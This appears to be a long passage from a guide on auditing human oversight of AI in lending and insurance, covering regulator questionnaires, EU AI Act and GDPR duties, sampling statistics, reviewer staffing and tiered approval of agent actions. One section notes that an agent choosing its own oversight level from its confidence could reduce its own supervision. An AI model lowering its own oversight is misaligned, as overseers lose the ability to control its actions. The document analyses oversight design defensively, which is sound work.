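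The sharpest disagreement was over generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique that can estimate, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident. In a July letter that NAIC published with the draft, ACLI asked to exclude these models because insurers understand them well and other rules already cover them. It cited the EU's insurance authority, which had concluded that the models' risks come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from their structure. Regulators kept the models in, arguing that they too can discriminate unfairly, but gave them separate columns in Exhibit A so that an examiner can set them aside. ACLI's evidence seems to favour the regulators, because if the risk comes from governance, examiners are right to ask about governance.

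ACLI also wanted Exhibit D deleted as burdensome and of little regulatory value. One insurer warned that it might be unable to supply the details for AI it licenses from a vendor. The regulators kept the exhibit, removed a repetitive column and let examiners adapt the list to the type of insurance. These changes don't help an insurer whose vendor refuses to answer, a problem that only its contract with the vendor is likely to fix.

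The industry got the changes it wanted on other points. The August version no longer covers AI used for legal and compliance work or for services to sales agents, and it defines "AI model", a term ACLI had complained was unclear. Insurers may also refer to answers they have already given another state, though regulators don't have to accept them.

Regulators have published more about the pilot's questions than about the insurers' AI. Terms such as "material financial impact" confused companies, and the staff rewrote several definitions. At the August meeting, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers were starting to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that the most consistent answer companies give about governance is that a human is in the loop, but that most of this comes up in conversation and few had shown much documentation. This is one analyst's impression,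 because AM Best does not collect this information formally.

By then the working group had renamed its "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement". PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the change was meant to reduce confusion, since the document is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. The group planned two more rounds of public comment and a decision at its national meeting in November. In early December 2026, it was still unconfirmed whether the group had adopted the supplement there.

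Two of the pilot states have also acted on their own. California is surveying insurers about their use and governance of AI, with replies due on 30 December (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a proposal that would also require insurers to have mechanisms for halting unauthorised AI actions.

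### What an EU authority can demand

The NAIC questions create no new duties, and an examiner who uses them must cite another legal authority for the request. The EU AI Act itself gives authorities powers over high-risk systems. Under Article 21, a provider must answer an authority's reasoned request with all the information and documentation needed to show that its system complies. The provider must also give access to the system's automatic logs, to the extent it controls them.

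The provider prepares the prescribed technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It includes an assessment of the human oversight the system needs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can also obtain the provider's training, validation and testing data sets, by remote access if appropriate. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and checks have proved insufficient. A provider or deployer that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

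If the bank buys its loan system, the vendor has the technical documentation and training data, while the bank's case-management software shows who reviewed each decline and for how long. An authority that asked only the vendor would learn how the oversight was designed, but not whether the bank's staff carried it out. The Act requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities, and a bank's financial supervisor usually has its own powers to inspect the bank's records.

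### The walkthrough

In a walkthrough, an examiner or auditor follows one case from start to finish with the people who handle it, using their screens and documents. At the bank, the examiner might ask a reviewer to open an application the AI recommended declining, find the income evidence and explain what would make them disagree with the recommendation. The examiner could then ask them to override the recommendation on a test case. This might reveal that an override needs a written justification and a manager's approval, while a confirmation takes one click. The policy may not mention this difference.

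The examiner should choose which reviewer to watch, because a manager will offer the best one. Even then, people work more carefully with an official next to them, so a walkthrough is good evidence of how the process can work but not of how it usually works.

Imsirovic told the regulators that a company should be able to produce an example of a person challenging an AI result, changing it or stopping the process. That is a reasonable minimum, but one example proves only that an override is possible. A bank with 1,000 reviews a day could find one even if its reviewers accepted nearly everything.

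For AI agents, Imsirovic looks for more concrete evidence: tested permissions, logs from which the company can reconstruct what the agent did, a way to stop it and return to a safe state, and a person with authority to override it. Staff can demonstrate the stop in a test environment. The examiner should also ask about the agent's settings, not just its model version. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the same models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they could use 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million. So if a bank approves a model and later gives it more time, tools or permissions, it is running a system that nobody has approved.

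### Two questions about every control

Auditors ask whether a control, such as the bank's review of declines, is well designed and whether it operated effectively. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the errors it is meant for when people carry it out properly. It operated effectively if competent people carried it out properly throughout the period under review.

A policy can show only whether a control is well designed. An auditor can read the bank's rule that reviewers must read the income evidence, and judge whether following it would expose a misread payslip. If reviewers saw only the AI's summary of the payslip, they could follow the rule perfectly and still miss the mistake, because the summary would repeat it. Even if the design is sound, the policy doesn't show whether reviewers followed it in March, when half of them were ill, or after a software update in June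 hid the evidence behind an extra menu. Imsirovic similarly said that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice, and that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence.

US accountants make the same distinction in their reports on outside service providers. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months. A bank that relies on a vendor's controls should ask for a Type 2 report.

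#### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits and the correction of problems. An independent certification body first checks whether the organisation is ready and then whether it has put the management system into practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certification body visits at least once a year during that time.

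The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working method for managing AI, so an examiner may reasonably spend less time on those basics. But it does not certify any particular AI system. The certification body samples evidence from across the organisation and does not estimate how often loan reviewers skip the payslips.

A certificate covers only the parts of an organisation within its stated scope. A vendor's certificate does not cover the bank's reviewers, and a bank could certify its AI development team while leaving out the department that reviews declines. The certificate also does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the EU AI Act. Only harmonised standards that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal can do that, and European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard for this purpose.

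### Tracing decisions and repeating the control

To find out whether the control operated, an auditor needs a sample of past decisions from the whole period, and the list it comes from matters as much as its size. A list of completed reviews supplied by the bank omits any decline that skipped review, so the auditor should start from the refusal letters and look for a review behind each one. The auditor can also compare totals. If the AI recommended 5,000 declines over five days and the review software holds only 4,940 reviews, the bank has to explain the other 60.

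For each selected case, the auditor collects the application, the AI's output, the record of the reviewer's actions and the letter, then checks that they all concern the same applicant and that the steps happened in the right order. If the bank can't connect one record to the others, the auditor counts this against the bank even if the decision was right, because the bank can't show that the control worked.

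The auditor can then repeat the control by reading the evidence the reviewer had and applying the policy again. This works best before the auditor sees the reviewer's decision, since an auditor can defer to a colleague's decision just as a reviewer defers to a machine's. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Under the Board's standard, asking alone is not enough.

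Two careful people can disagree about an applicant with irregular income, so disagreement alone does not mean that the reviewer failed. The bank and the auditor should agree in advance on what counts as a failure. For the sampling below, a review fails if the reviewer did not open the income evidence or if the decision clearly breaks the lending policy. The review that took four seconds would probably fail. Checking whether reviewers notice errors when they do read the evidence requires a separate test, with known errors placed in their queue.

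### What 60 clean reviews prove

Suppose an auditor draws 60 loan reviews at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all 60 pass is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 4.9%. At 1,000 reviews a day, a sample with no failures is still consistent with up to 49 failed reviews a day.

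With one failure among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%. The auditor now includes the chance of exactly one failure as well as none, and solves (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ + 60*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ = 0.05. Insurance examiners have traditionally compared sample error rates with benchmarks of 7% for claims and 10% for most other work. The sample's failure rate of 1.7% is well below both, but the true rate could still be above 7%.

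The size of the population hardly matters. If the auditor drew the 60 from a single day's 1,000 reviews rather than a whole year's, the limit after a clean sample would fall only from 4.9% to 4.7%. Random selection matters much more, because the formula doesn't apply if a team leader picks the files. Deliberately picking suspicious cases, such as reviews that took under ten seconds, is a good way for an auditor to find problems, but it can't give a failure rate for all reviews.

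A clean sample is also weak evidence about any small group within it. If five of the 60 reviews took place on Saturdays and all five passed, the true failure rate on Saturdays could still be as high as 45%. An auditor who suspects a problem with the weekend shift needs a separate sample of that shift's reviews.

### Why the sample should depend on the tier

It makes more sense to base the sample size on the failure rate that would be tolerable, given the harm a failure could do, than to take 60 cases from every system. A fixed sample gives the same assurance about a tool that sorts internal mail as about one that refuses loans. The tolerable rates below are illustrative, and the sample sizes follow from them at 95% confidence.

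| Internal tier | Tolerable failure rate | Reviews needed if none fails | Reviews needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Moderate | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| High | 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Critical | 1% | 299 | 473 |

Suppose the bank has one high-tier, three moderate-tier and six low-tier systems with human review. Sampling 60 reviews from each of the ten systems takes 600 tests. Sampling by tier takes 149 + 177 + 174 = 500 tests if nothing fails, and lowers the limit for the high-tier system from 4.9% to 2%. The bank gives up some certainty about its low-tier systems, where a failure does less harm.

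The auditor should choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures before starting. Otherwise the auditor may keep adding cases after a failure until the result looks acceptable, which makes the stated confidence too high. Allowing for one failure from the start requires more tests, but it avoids rejecting a good control because of one isolated failure.

Sampling is unnecessary where a computer can check every case. If the bank's software records whether a reviewer opened the income evidence, the auditor can test that for the whole year and use sampling only for questions that need human judgement. Sampling is also unsuitable for controls that rarely operate. The fraud blocker's main human control is that someone can turn it off. If staff used or rehearsed the shutdown four times in a year, the auditor should examine all four.

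### Findings and remediation

A useful finding gives the rule, what the auditor observed, the cause and the consequences. At the bank it might read: "Policy requires reviewers to open the income evidence before confirming a decline. In 3 of 60 randomly selected reviews, the reviewer did not do so." The best estimate of the failure rate is 5%, or 50 reviews a day, and at 95% confidence it could be as high as 12.4%. The cause might be the June software update, a careless reviewer or a target of too many files per hour, and each needs a different remedy.

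The bank has to correct any wrongful refusals as well as fix the process. Correcting only the three files in the sample would leave out nearly everyone affected. If the update was the cause, the bank should find every decline since June that a reviewer confirmed without opening the evidence, have someone review those applications properly, and contact the people it wrongly refused.

How quickly an organization must act depends on who made the finding. An internal auditor agrees on a deadline with managers and reports delays to the board. A US bank examiner can issue a Matter Requiring Attention if the problem is serious enough. Under the EU AI Act, if an authority finds that a high-risk system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the operator to correct or withdraw the system within at most 15 working days.

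A finding should stay open until someone has tested the remedy. Suppose the bank changes its software so that the "confirm" button works only after the reviewer has opened the income evidence. The auditor can check the new design the same day, but to test how it operates, they need a sample drawn from several weeks of reviews made after the change. The auditor should also check how long the evidence stayed open, since a hurried reviewer can open a payslip and close it without reading it.

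## Designing oversight from the facts that must be proved

If a bank's software doesn't record whether a reviewer opened an applicant's payslips, nobody can establish a year later whether the reviewer did. The bank can avoid such gaps by first listing the facts an outsider will need to establish, then deciding what record would prove each one, and finally arranging the work so that staff create those records by doing their jobs.

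Organisations tend to skip the last step. A tick in a box labelled "I have read the income evidence" records only that someone ticked the box. If the payslips open only inside the review screen, opening them creates a better record and takes no extra time. The loan bank might start with the five facts below.

| Fact to prove | Record that would establish it | How the work produces it |
|---|---|---|
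| A person reviewed the decline before the letter went out | The times of the review and the letter, both tied to the same application | The software prints a refusal only after a completed review |
| The reviewer saw the evidence, not just the AI's summary | Which documents the reviewer opened | Payslips open only inside the review screen |
| The reviewer could have decided otherwise | The reviewer's authority on that day | Confirming and overriding take the same number of clicks, and neither needs a manager |
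| The reviewer had enough time | Files and staff on duty each day | The queue gives reviewers only as many files as their hours allow |
| Someone could have stopped the system | Results of stop drills | Staff rehearse the stop every quarter |

Some facts won't fit this table. For example, the record of a single review can't establish that the reviewer was paying attention. A bank that lists only what its software can count will have strong evidence of what reviewers clicked but will leave out facts like this one.

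### What a record needs in order to answer a question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record can support a finding. The test covers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether a person could have intervened in a decision. A record passes only if some procedure can recover the right answer from its contents. The test does not cover fairness or robustness, because they concern patterns across many decisions.

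Under Janssen's criterion, a record can be used to answer a question only if it is typed and contains the relation on which the answer depends. A typed record identifies events by their legally relevant category ("personal data" rather than "file 7"). The relation may be who had authority, what was derived from what, or which event came first. Janssen applies the criterion to four questions, each time starting from a log that holds only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it.

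- **Did protected data leave the controlled environment?** The log has an entry for a sent message. It lacks the category of the contents and whether the recipient was outside the boundary.
- **Did an information barrier hold?** One AI agent reads confidential documents about a company takeover, and another sends a message to the trading desk. The system permits both actions. The answer depends on whether anything in the message came from the documents.
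- **Was delegated authority valid when someone used it?** The log has the use, but not when the authority began, what it covered or whether anyone had already withdrawn it.
- **Was a human able to intervene?** The log has the execution. It lacks whether anyone held the authority to stop it at that moment, and whether they had a usable intervention window.

The fourth question matters most for oversight. The loan system produced the decline at 10:42, and a reviewer confirmed it at 11:05. A bare log would contain the same entries whether the reviewer had the authority to override the decline before the letter left that evening or needed approval from a manager who was on holiday. The bank therefore needs a record of who could override each decision at the time and when each letter could no longer be recalled.

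Meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Janssen points out that a record can have both features and still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest, and that the reviewer it describes may have been incompetent. Tamper protection doesn't help with missing content, because it shows only that nobody altered what is there. The criterion also can't cover information that moves outside the instrumented systems, for example when an employee reads from one screen and types into another.

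Janssen assumes a log that doesn't record authority or timing, then shows that it can't be used to answer questions about authority and timing. As logic, that is close to trivial. The criterion is useful only if real organisations keep records with these gaps, which is an empirical matter. Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if records in use already include both features. There is some reason to think that many don't. On Janssen's reading, the EU AI Act's logging article does not require anyone to label the recorded events by legal category or link them, so a provider could meet the logging duty and still leave the fourth question open.

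An examiner also rarely works from a single log. A relation missing from one log may be in a staff rota, a list of permissions or a print schedule. This makes the criterion easier to satisfy, because the bank can link to its permissions history instead of copying it into every case.

In an experiment Janssen has designed, three panels of experts would answer the four questions about the same cases. The first panel would get the bare log, the second would also get a map showing what each item came from, and the third would get both typing and relations. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is false or trivial. As of July 2026, recruitment was pending and there were no results. It would be unsurprising if the third panel did best, so a more useful finding would be how often experts with the bare log guess instead of answering "cannot determine", because an examiner could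 make the same mistake.

### Five abilities an overseer must have

Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides a list of facts to prove about a high-risk system. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must supply the system so that its overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out, so the provider and deployer will usually each hold part of the evidence. The features below are suggestions for the loan system, not requirements of the Act.

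| Ability | Design feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | A guide to applicants the model handles badly, such as those with irregular income; a display of the day's decline rate beside the usual 25% | Results of reviewer training; alerts and what staff did about them |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The reviewer enters a provisional view before the screen reveals the recommendation | How often the provisional view differed from the AI's, and which one prevailed |
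| Interpret the output correctly | Each stated reason appears next to the document it came from | Exercises in which reviewers explain an output and find its source |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Overriding is as easy as confirming | Permissions, past overrides and managers' instructions about them |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A control that suspends recommendations and sends new applications to staff | Dated drills, with the time each one took |

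Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these facts to prove, because a training certificate shows only that someone attended. Asking reviewers for a provisional view before they see the system's output produces better evidence, and the EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent. It also makes more work for reviewers, who have to read the file before getting any help from the machine. Explanations need care too, because a simple, fluent one can make a wrong output more convincing.

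Staff may have formal permission to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A list of user permissions would have misled an examiner, so the evidence should also include managers' instructions.

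Article 14 also leaves out reviewers' motives. The EDPS draws on research that identifies four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to use both, and intentions that fit the role. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts from 2016 to 2019, did not meet the last condition. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets. The bank should therefore keep a record of its reviewers' performance targets with the evidence of their powers, since a bonus for files closed per hour would undermine most of the design features in the table.

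#### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users, so the exception could cover much of the technology's use.

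The system must also be able to log who verified each result. Here the legislators themselves started from a fact that someone will need to prove, then required the record that proves it.

The EDPS distinguishes sequential checking, in which a second person reviews the first one's decision, from parallel checking, in which neither knows what the other decided. The word "separately" fits parallel checking better, and the choice could affect how many errors get through. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 4%. If the second checker knows the first said yes, the figure could be much closer to 20%. Even in parallel checking, the same blurred photograph may fool both people.

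### Choosing an oversight position for each tier

Within each tier, the intervention window limits what kind of oversight is possible. The table gives a starting point for the bank's four internal tiers.

| Tier | If people can act before the effect | If they can't | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | After-the-fact review of a small sample | The same | Errors are cheap to correct, so delaying every output would cost more than it saves |
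| Moderate | Prior approval of uncertain outputs; after-the-fact review of a sample of the rest | Live monitoring of totals | One error is tolerable, but a long run of them isn't |
| High | Prior approval of every output that could seriously harm someone; live monitoring and sampling of the rest | Live monitoring with automatic limits, and fast correction of individual errors | A single wrong output can do a person lasting harm |
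| Critical | Prior approval, by two people if the action is irreversible, plus live monitoring | Constant live monitoring, automatic limits and a rehearsed stop | One failure could kill someone or halt essential work, so safety can't rest on one person's attention |

The loan system is in the high tier, so a person approves each decline before it takes effect, and loan approvals are monitored live and sampled. Wrong approvals can hurt people too, so the sample should include more of the loans that are large relative to the borrower's income.

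The fraud blocker is in the critical tier, but nobody can approve a card payment in a fraction of a second, so its oversight has to rely on the third column. An automatic limit might suspend the blocker's newest update if that version blocks more than three times the usual share of payments. People would then decide what to do.

### The time condition

Oversight before the effect works only if the overseer can finish in time:

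time to notice + time to understand + time to act < intervention window

Suppose the bank prints its refusal letters at 6 p.m. A decline made at 10:42 a.m. leaves more than seven hours for review. Even if the file waits three hours in the queue and a reviewer needs four minutes to understand it and a few seconds to change the decision, the review finishes well before the letter prints. A decline made at 5:58 p.m. leaves two minutes. If the print run includes files that nobody has reviewed, the bank doesn't have prior approval in the late afternoon, even if its policy requires it. Holding the unreviewed letters until the next day solves the problem.

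Suppose the fraud blocker lets a bank transfer through and the money leaves 30 seconds later. An analyst who needs 10 seconds to notice an alert, 45 to review the customer's history and 5 to place a hold will finish 30 seconds too late. Training is unlikely to fix this, because even an analyst who reviewed the history in 20 seconds would be 5 seconds late. The bank could delay large transfers to new recipients by ten minutes, cap the amount that can leave immediately, or have the software hold suspicious transfers until a person releases them, though each option would make some honest customers wait.

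Averages are misleading in this calculation. If interventions take 20 seconds on average but one in ten takes more than 30, one in ten will miss a 30-second window. The bank should measure response times in unannounced drills and compare the window with a slow response time, such as the time within which staff complete 99% of interventions.

There is often no upper limit on how long a person may take to notice a problem. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS, and US investigators also found that Uber's design had not done enough to ensure that she was supervising the car. People's attention drifts when they watch a system that nearly always works, so a person monitoring one live needs something to do. The EDPS recommends short, periodic prompts that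 require the person to re-engage with the state of the system.

### How many reviewers the promise requires

The number of reviewers needed on duty is the number of cases a day multiplied by the minutes per case, divided by the minutes each person can spend reviewing in a day. The figures below are illustrative and assume each person spends six hours a day reviewing.

| | 4 minutes per review | 10 minutes per review |
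|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 reviews | 67 hours | 167 hours |
| Reviewers on duty | 12 | 28 |
| Reviewers employed, if 15% are absent on a given day | 15 | 33 |
| Reviewers on duty if declines rise to 1,200 a day | 14 | 34 |

An examiner can also work from staff hours to the time available per file. Twelve reviewers working six hours each have 4.3 minutes for each of 1,000 files. If reading the income evidence properly takes 10 minutes, they can handle 432, and the other 568 get a hurried review or none. The examiner can find this out without opening a case file, using only the staff rota and the daily count of declines.

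The bank should therefore measure how many minutes a review takes instead of deriving the figure from its budget. It could ask a few experienced reviewers to work through a hundred varied applications with no target, and use the slower cases to plan for days when many applicants have complicated incomes. It also needs a rule for days when the queue exceeds capacity, and letting letters wait is a reasonable one. The usual response is to tell everyone to speed up, which turns the review into a formality on exactly the days when something may have gone wrong with the model.

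#### Reviewing fewer cases more thoroughly

Reviewing some files carefully for 10 minutes each may prevent more harm than reviewing all of them for four minutes each. Suppose the system is uncertain about 300 of the 1,000 declines. The bank reviews those, plus a random 10% of the other 700. That makes 370 reviews, which at 10 minutes each take about 62 hours and require 11 reviewers.

This saving means that nobody reads the refusals of the other 630 applicants. If 2% of the 700 confident declines are wrong, the random sample will include an average of 1.4 of the 14 errors each day. Over 20 working days, reviewers could find 28 errors, enough to reveal a common cause, but about 252 other people would have received wrong refusals that nobody reviewed. Some errors also don't lower the system's confidence score. A model that misreads a weekly wage as a monthly one may still decline the loan with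 high confidence.

The EDPS accepts sampling when there are too many cases to review in full, with higher rates for risky or low-confidence cases and enough variety to reveal problems in particular groups. It warns that people outside the sample may have no route to redress. Sampling is often the right compromise for a moderate-tier system. For 1,000 loan refusals, a better alternative is to spend two minutes on every file and pass the 200 most doubtful to a colleague for ten more minutes each. This takes 4,000 minutes, the same as spending four minutes on every file, and a person sees every refusal. The weakness is that reviewers could easily start clicking "confirm" out of habit during the two-minute check.

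### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Cursory or missing review also has legal consequences in the EU. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing credit is a standard example. The GDPR allows exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then offer safeguards, including human intervention on request. The bank's 630 unread refusals would count as solely automated decisions, so the bank would need one of these exceptions.

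In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that, in effect, it only calculated scores and banks made the decisions. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in protection. The Court based its decision on the score's practical influence, relying on the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

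The Court didn't say how strong the influence must be. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq notes that the key phrase, "draws strongly", is open to interpretation, and argues that relevant human intervention takes a decision outside Article 22. PwC Legal advises financial firms to put genuine human intervention in place, but neither source gives a threshold. Guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

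Later cases have depended on what happened inside the organisation. In September 2025 the Austrian data-protection authority decided the case of a customer whose application an energy supplier had confirmed and then rejected within about a minute. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, the authority reconstructed the process, found no human involvement, and applied Article 22 to the credit bureau KSV1870, whose score had been decisive. It barred the bureau from supplying scores about that customer for automated decisions without consent.

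The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for unlawful automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed and that the authority found no human review at all. The case therefore does little to show where token review ends and real review begins. In an earlier case closer to that line, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023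 for several drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA again on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted to know how the credit bureau had calculated their scores. It set aside the earlier judgments, and a court in Dresden must rehear the cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) identifies the deciding question as whether a company made its contract decision depend decisively on the score. SCHUFA need not disclose more for now, but the court also strengthened consumers' position on proof, as mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports. The best evidence of how much a decision depended on the score is usually in the lender's files, since a credit bureau doesn't see how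 its customers use a score.

None of these rulings sets a minimum review time or override rate. A bank whose reviewers confirm 998 of 1,000 declines in a few seconds each is in a weak position, although a high rate of agreement could also mean that the model is good. Evidence of the reviewers' authority, information and time helps to show whether they agreed because the model was good or because their review was cursory. Such evidence may soon matter outside lending, because the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

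### Overseeing agents action by action

An AI agent may take dozens of steps on one loan application, and a reviewer who had to approve each one would soon stop reading. The usual solution is to set the level of oversight according to the action.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for agents that help banks respond to cyberattacks. The level depends on the type of action, the severity of the problem, the agent's confidence and whether the action is reversible. The last column applies this scheme to the loan agent.

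| Level | Kind of action | What it requires | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible lookups, sorting and summaries | Nothing | Reading a payslip |
| 2 | Medium impact or limited confidence, but reversible | An analyst's countersignature | Correcting the applicant's stored income |
| 3 | Severe, hard to reverse or binding on a customer | Approval by a named person, with a written reason | Sending a refusal |

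Sorting actions requires thinking about their less obvious effects. In some countries, even a credit-bureau lookup leaves a mark on the applicant's credit record that other lenders can see. Fatouros and colleagues put an agent's changes to its own long-term memory at level 2 or above, because a false entry could distort many later decisions.

In their worked example, an agent examines an email that appears to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. It rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator. Both actions are reversible, so the case goes to level 2 and the work stops until an analyst countersigns. Waiting is sensible for the notice but could be a mistake for the hold, because the money might leave before the analyst responds. When a protective action is easy to undo, the agent should usually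 take it first and have a human review it immediately afterwards.

A more serious weakness of the proposal is that the main agent chooses the level, partly from its own confidence, so an agent that is wrong but confident can reduce its own supervision. Fixed rules outside the model should set a minimum level for each type of action, and the agent should only be able to raise it. The planned evaluation would also accept an average score of 0.9 for correct routing, which could hide an occasional level 3 action that went through at level 1. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet run that evaluation or tested the design in operation.

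Approving each action separately also misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. In Janssen's takeover example, a reviewer would have no reason to object to either agent's action on its own. Whoever approves the message needs to know where its contents came from.

#### Escalation, stopping and absent approvers

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), another untested architecture proposal, would send each request to a person in an accountable role instead of to just any human. An agent that delegates work may pass on less authority than it has but never more, so a loan agent that may only request documents cannot get a second agent to send the refusal. The proposal also treats the human decision, including what the approver saw at the time, as evidence in its own right.

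Stopping an agent safely takes more than switching it off. If someone halts the loan agent after it has sent a refusal but before it has updated the file, the next employee may approve a loan that the applicant believes the bank has refused. A safe stop prevents new work, withdraws the agent's permissions, completes or reverses anything half done, and queues the open applications for staff. Switching off the fraud blocker would let fraudulent payments through, so a safe stop might replace it with simple rules that allow small payments and hold large ones.

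Eventually, an agent's request for approval will go unanswered. Sharma and Shah want organisations to plan for this as they would for any other failure, with a time limit, a substitute approver, a safe fallback or an end to the task. The right choice depends on which mistake the bank can undo. A refusal awaiting approval might go to a second reviewer after four hours and then wait until morning, because sending the letter late does less harm than sending a wrong one. A suspicious transfer at 3 a.m. might stay on hold while the system calls the duty manager, but not indefinitely, since the customer may be paying for urgent medical treatment.

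Silence should never count as approval for an irreversible action. The bank should also track how many approval requests time out, by hour and by day. If a tenth of requests expire on Sunday nights, the bank has no effective prior approval at those times and needs either another approver on duty or tighter limits on what the agent can do on Sundays.

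## Writing the oversight file for each system

Several authorities ask for some of the information that belongs in an oversight file, but none prescribes a single document for it. The EU AI Act divides it among the provider's technical documentation, the instructions for use and, for some systems, the deployer's impact assessment. OSFI expects Canadian institutions to keep an inventory and life-cycle documentation. The *AI RMF Playbook*, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests ways to document oversight. NIST is revising the framework that the Playbook accompanies, so an organisation that follows the Playbook should note which version it used.

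### The eight entries

Each entry depends on the ones above it. An author needs to know the tier before judging whether prior approval is enough, and to choose the oversight position before deciding what powers a reviewer needs. In the table, article and annex numbers refer to the EU AI Act, and codes such as MAP 3.5 refer to numbered parts of the Playbook.

| Entry | What to write | Source |
|---|---|---|
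| Purpose and limits | What the system does, for whom, and which uses nobody has approved | OSFI's inventory fields; Article 13(3)(b) |
| Tier | The rating and the reasons for it | OSFI's risk rating |
| Oversight position | Who can act before each kind of output takes effect, and why that is enough | Annex IV, points 2(e) and 3; NIST, MAP 3.5 |
| Roles | Overseers and deputies, with their powers and training | Article 26(2); NIST, GOVERN 3.2 |
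| Display | The evidence, output and explanation on the overseer's screen | Article 13(3)(d) |
| Override, escalation and stop | The steps, who may take them, and what replaces the system | NIST, MANAGE 2.4; OSFI on contingency plans |
| Thresholds | A number, the action it triggers, and who must act by when | OSFI on monitoring; NIST, MEASURE 2.8 |
| Approvals | Who approved the system, its known weaknesses, any exceptions and the next review date | OSFI's inventory fields and approval process |

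The reasons for the tier should not mention the human reviewer. The European Commission took the same view of the EU AI Act's high-risk category in its draft guidelines of May 2026, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

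The justification for the oversight position should be based on evidence. NIST considers it vital to evaluate oversight procedures before a critical or high-stakes system goes into use. For the loan system, the bank could cite timed trial reviews.

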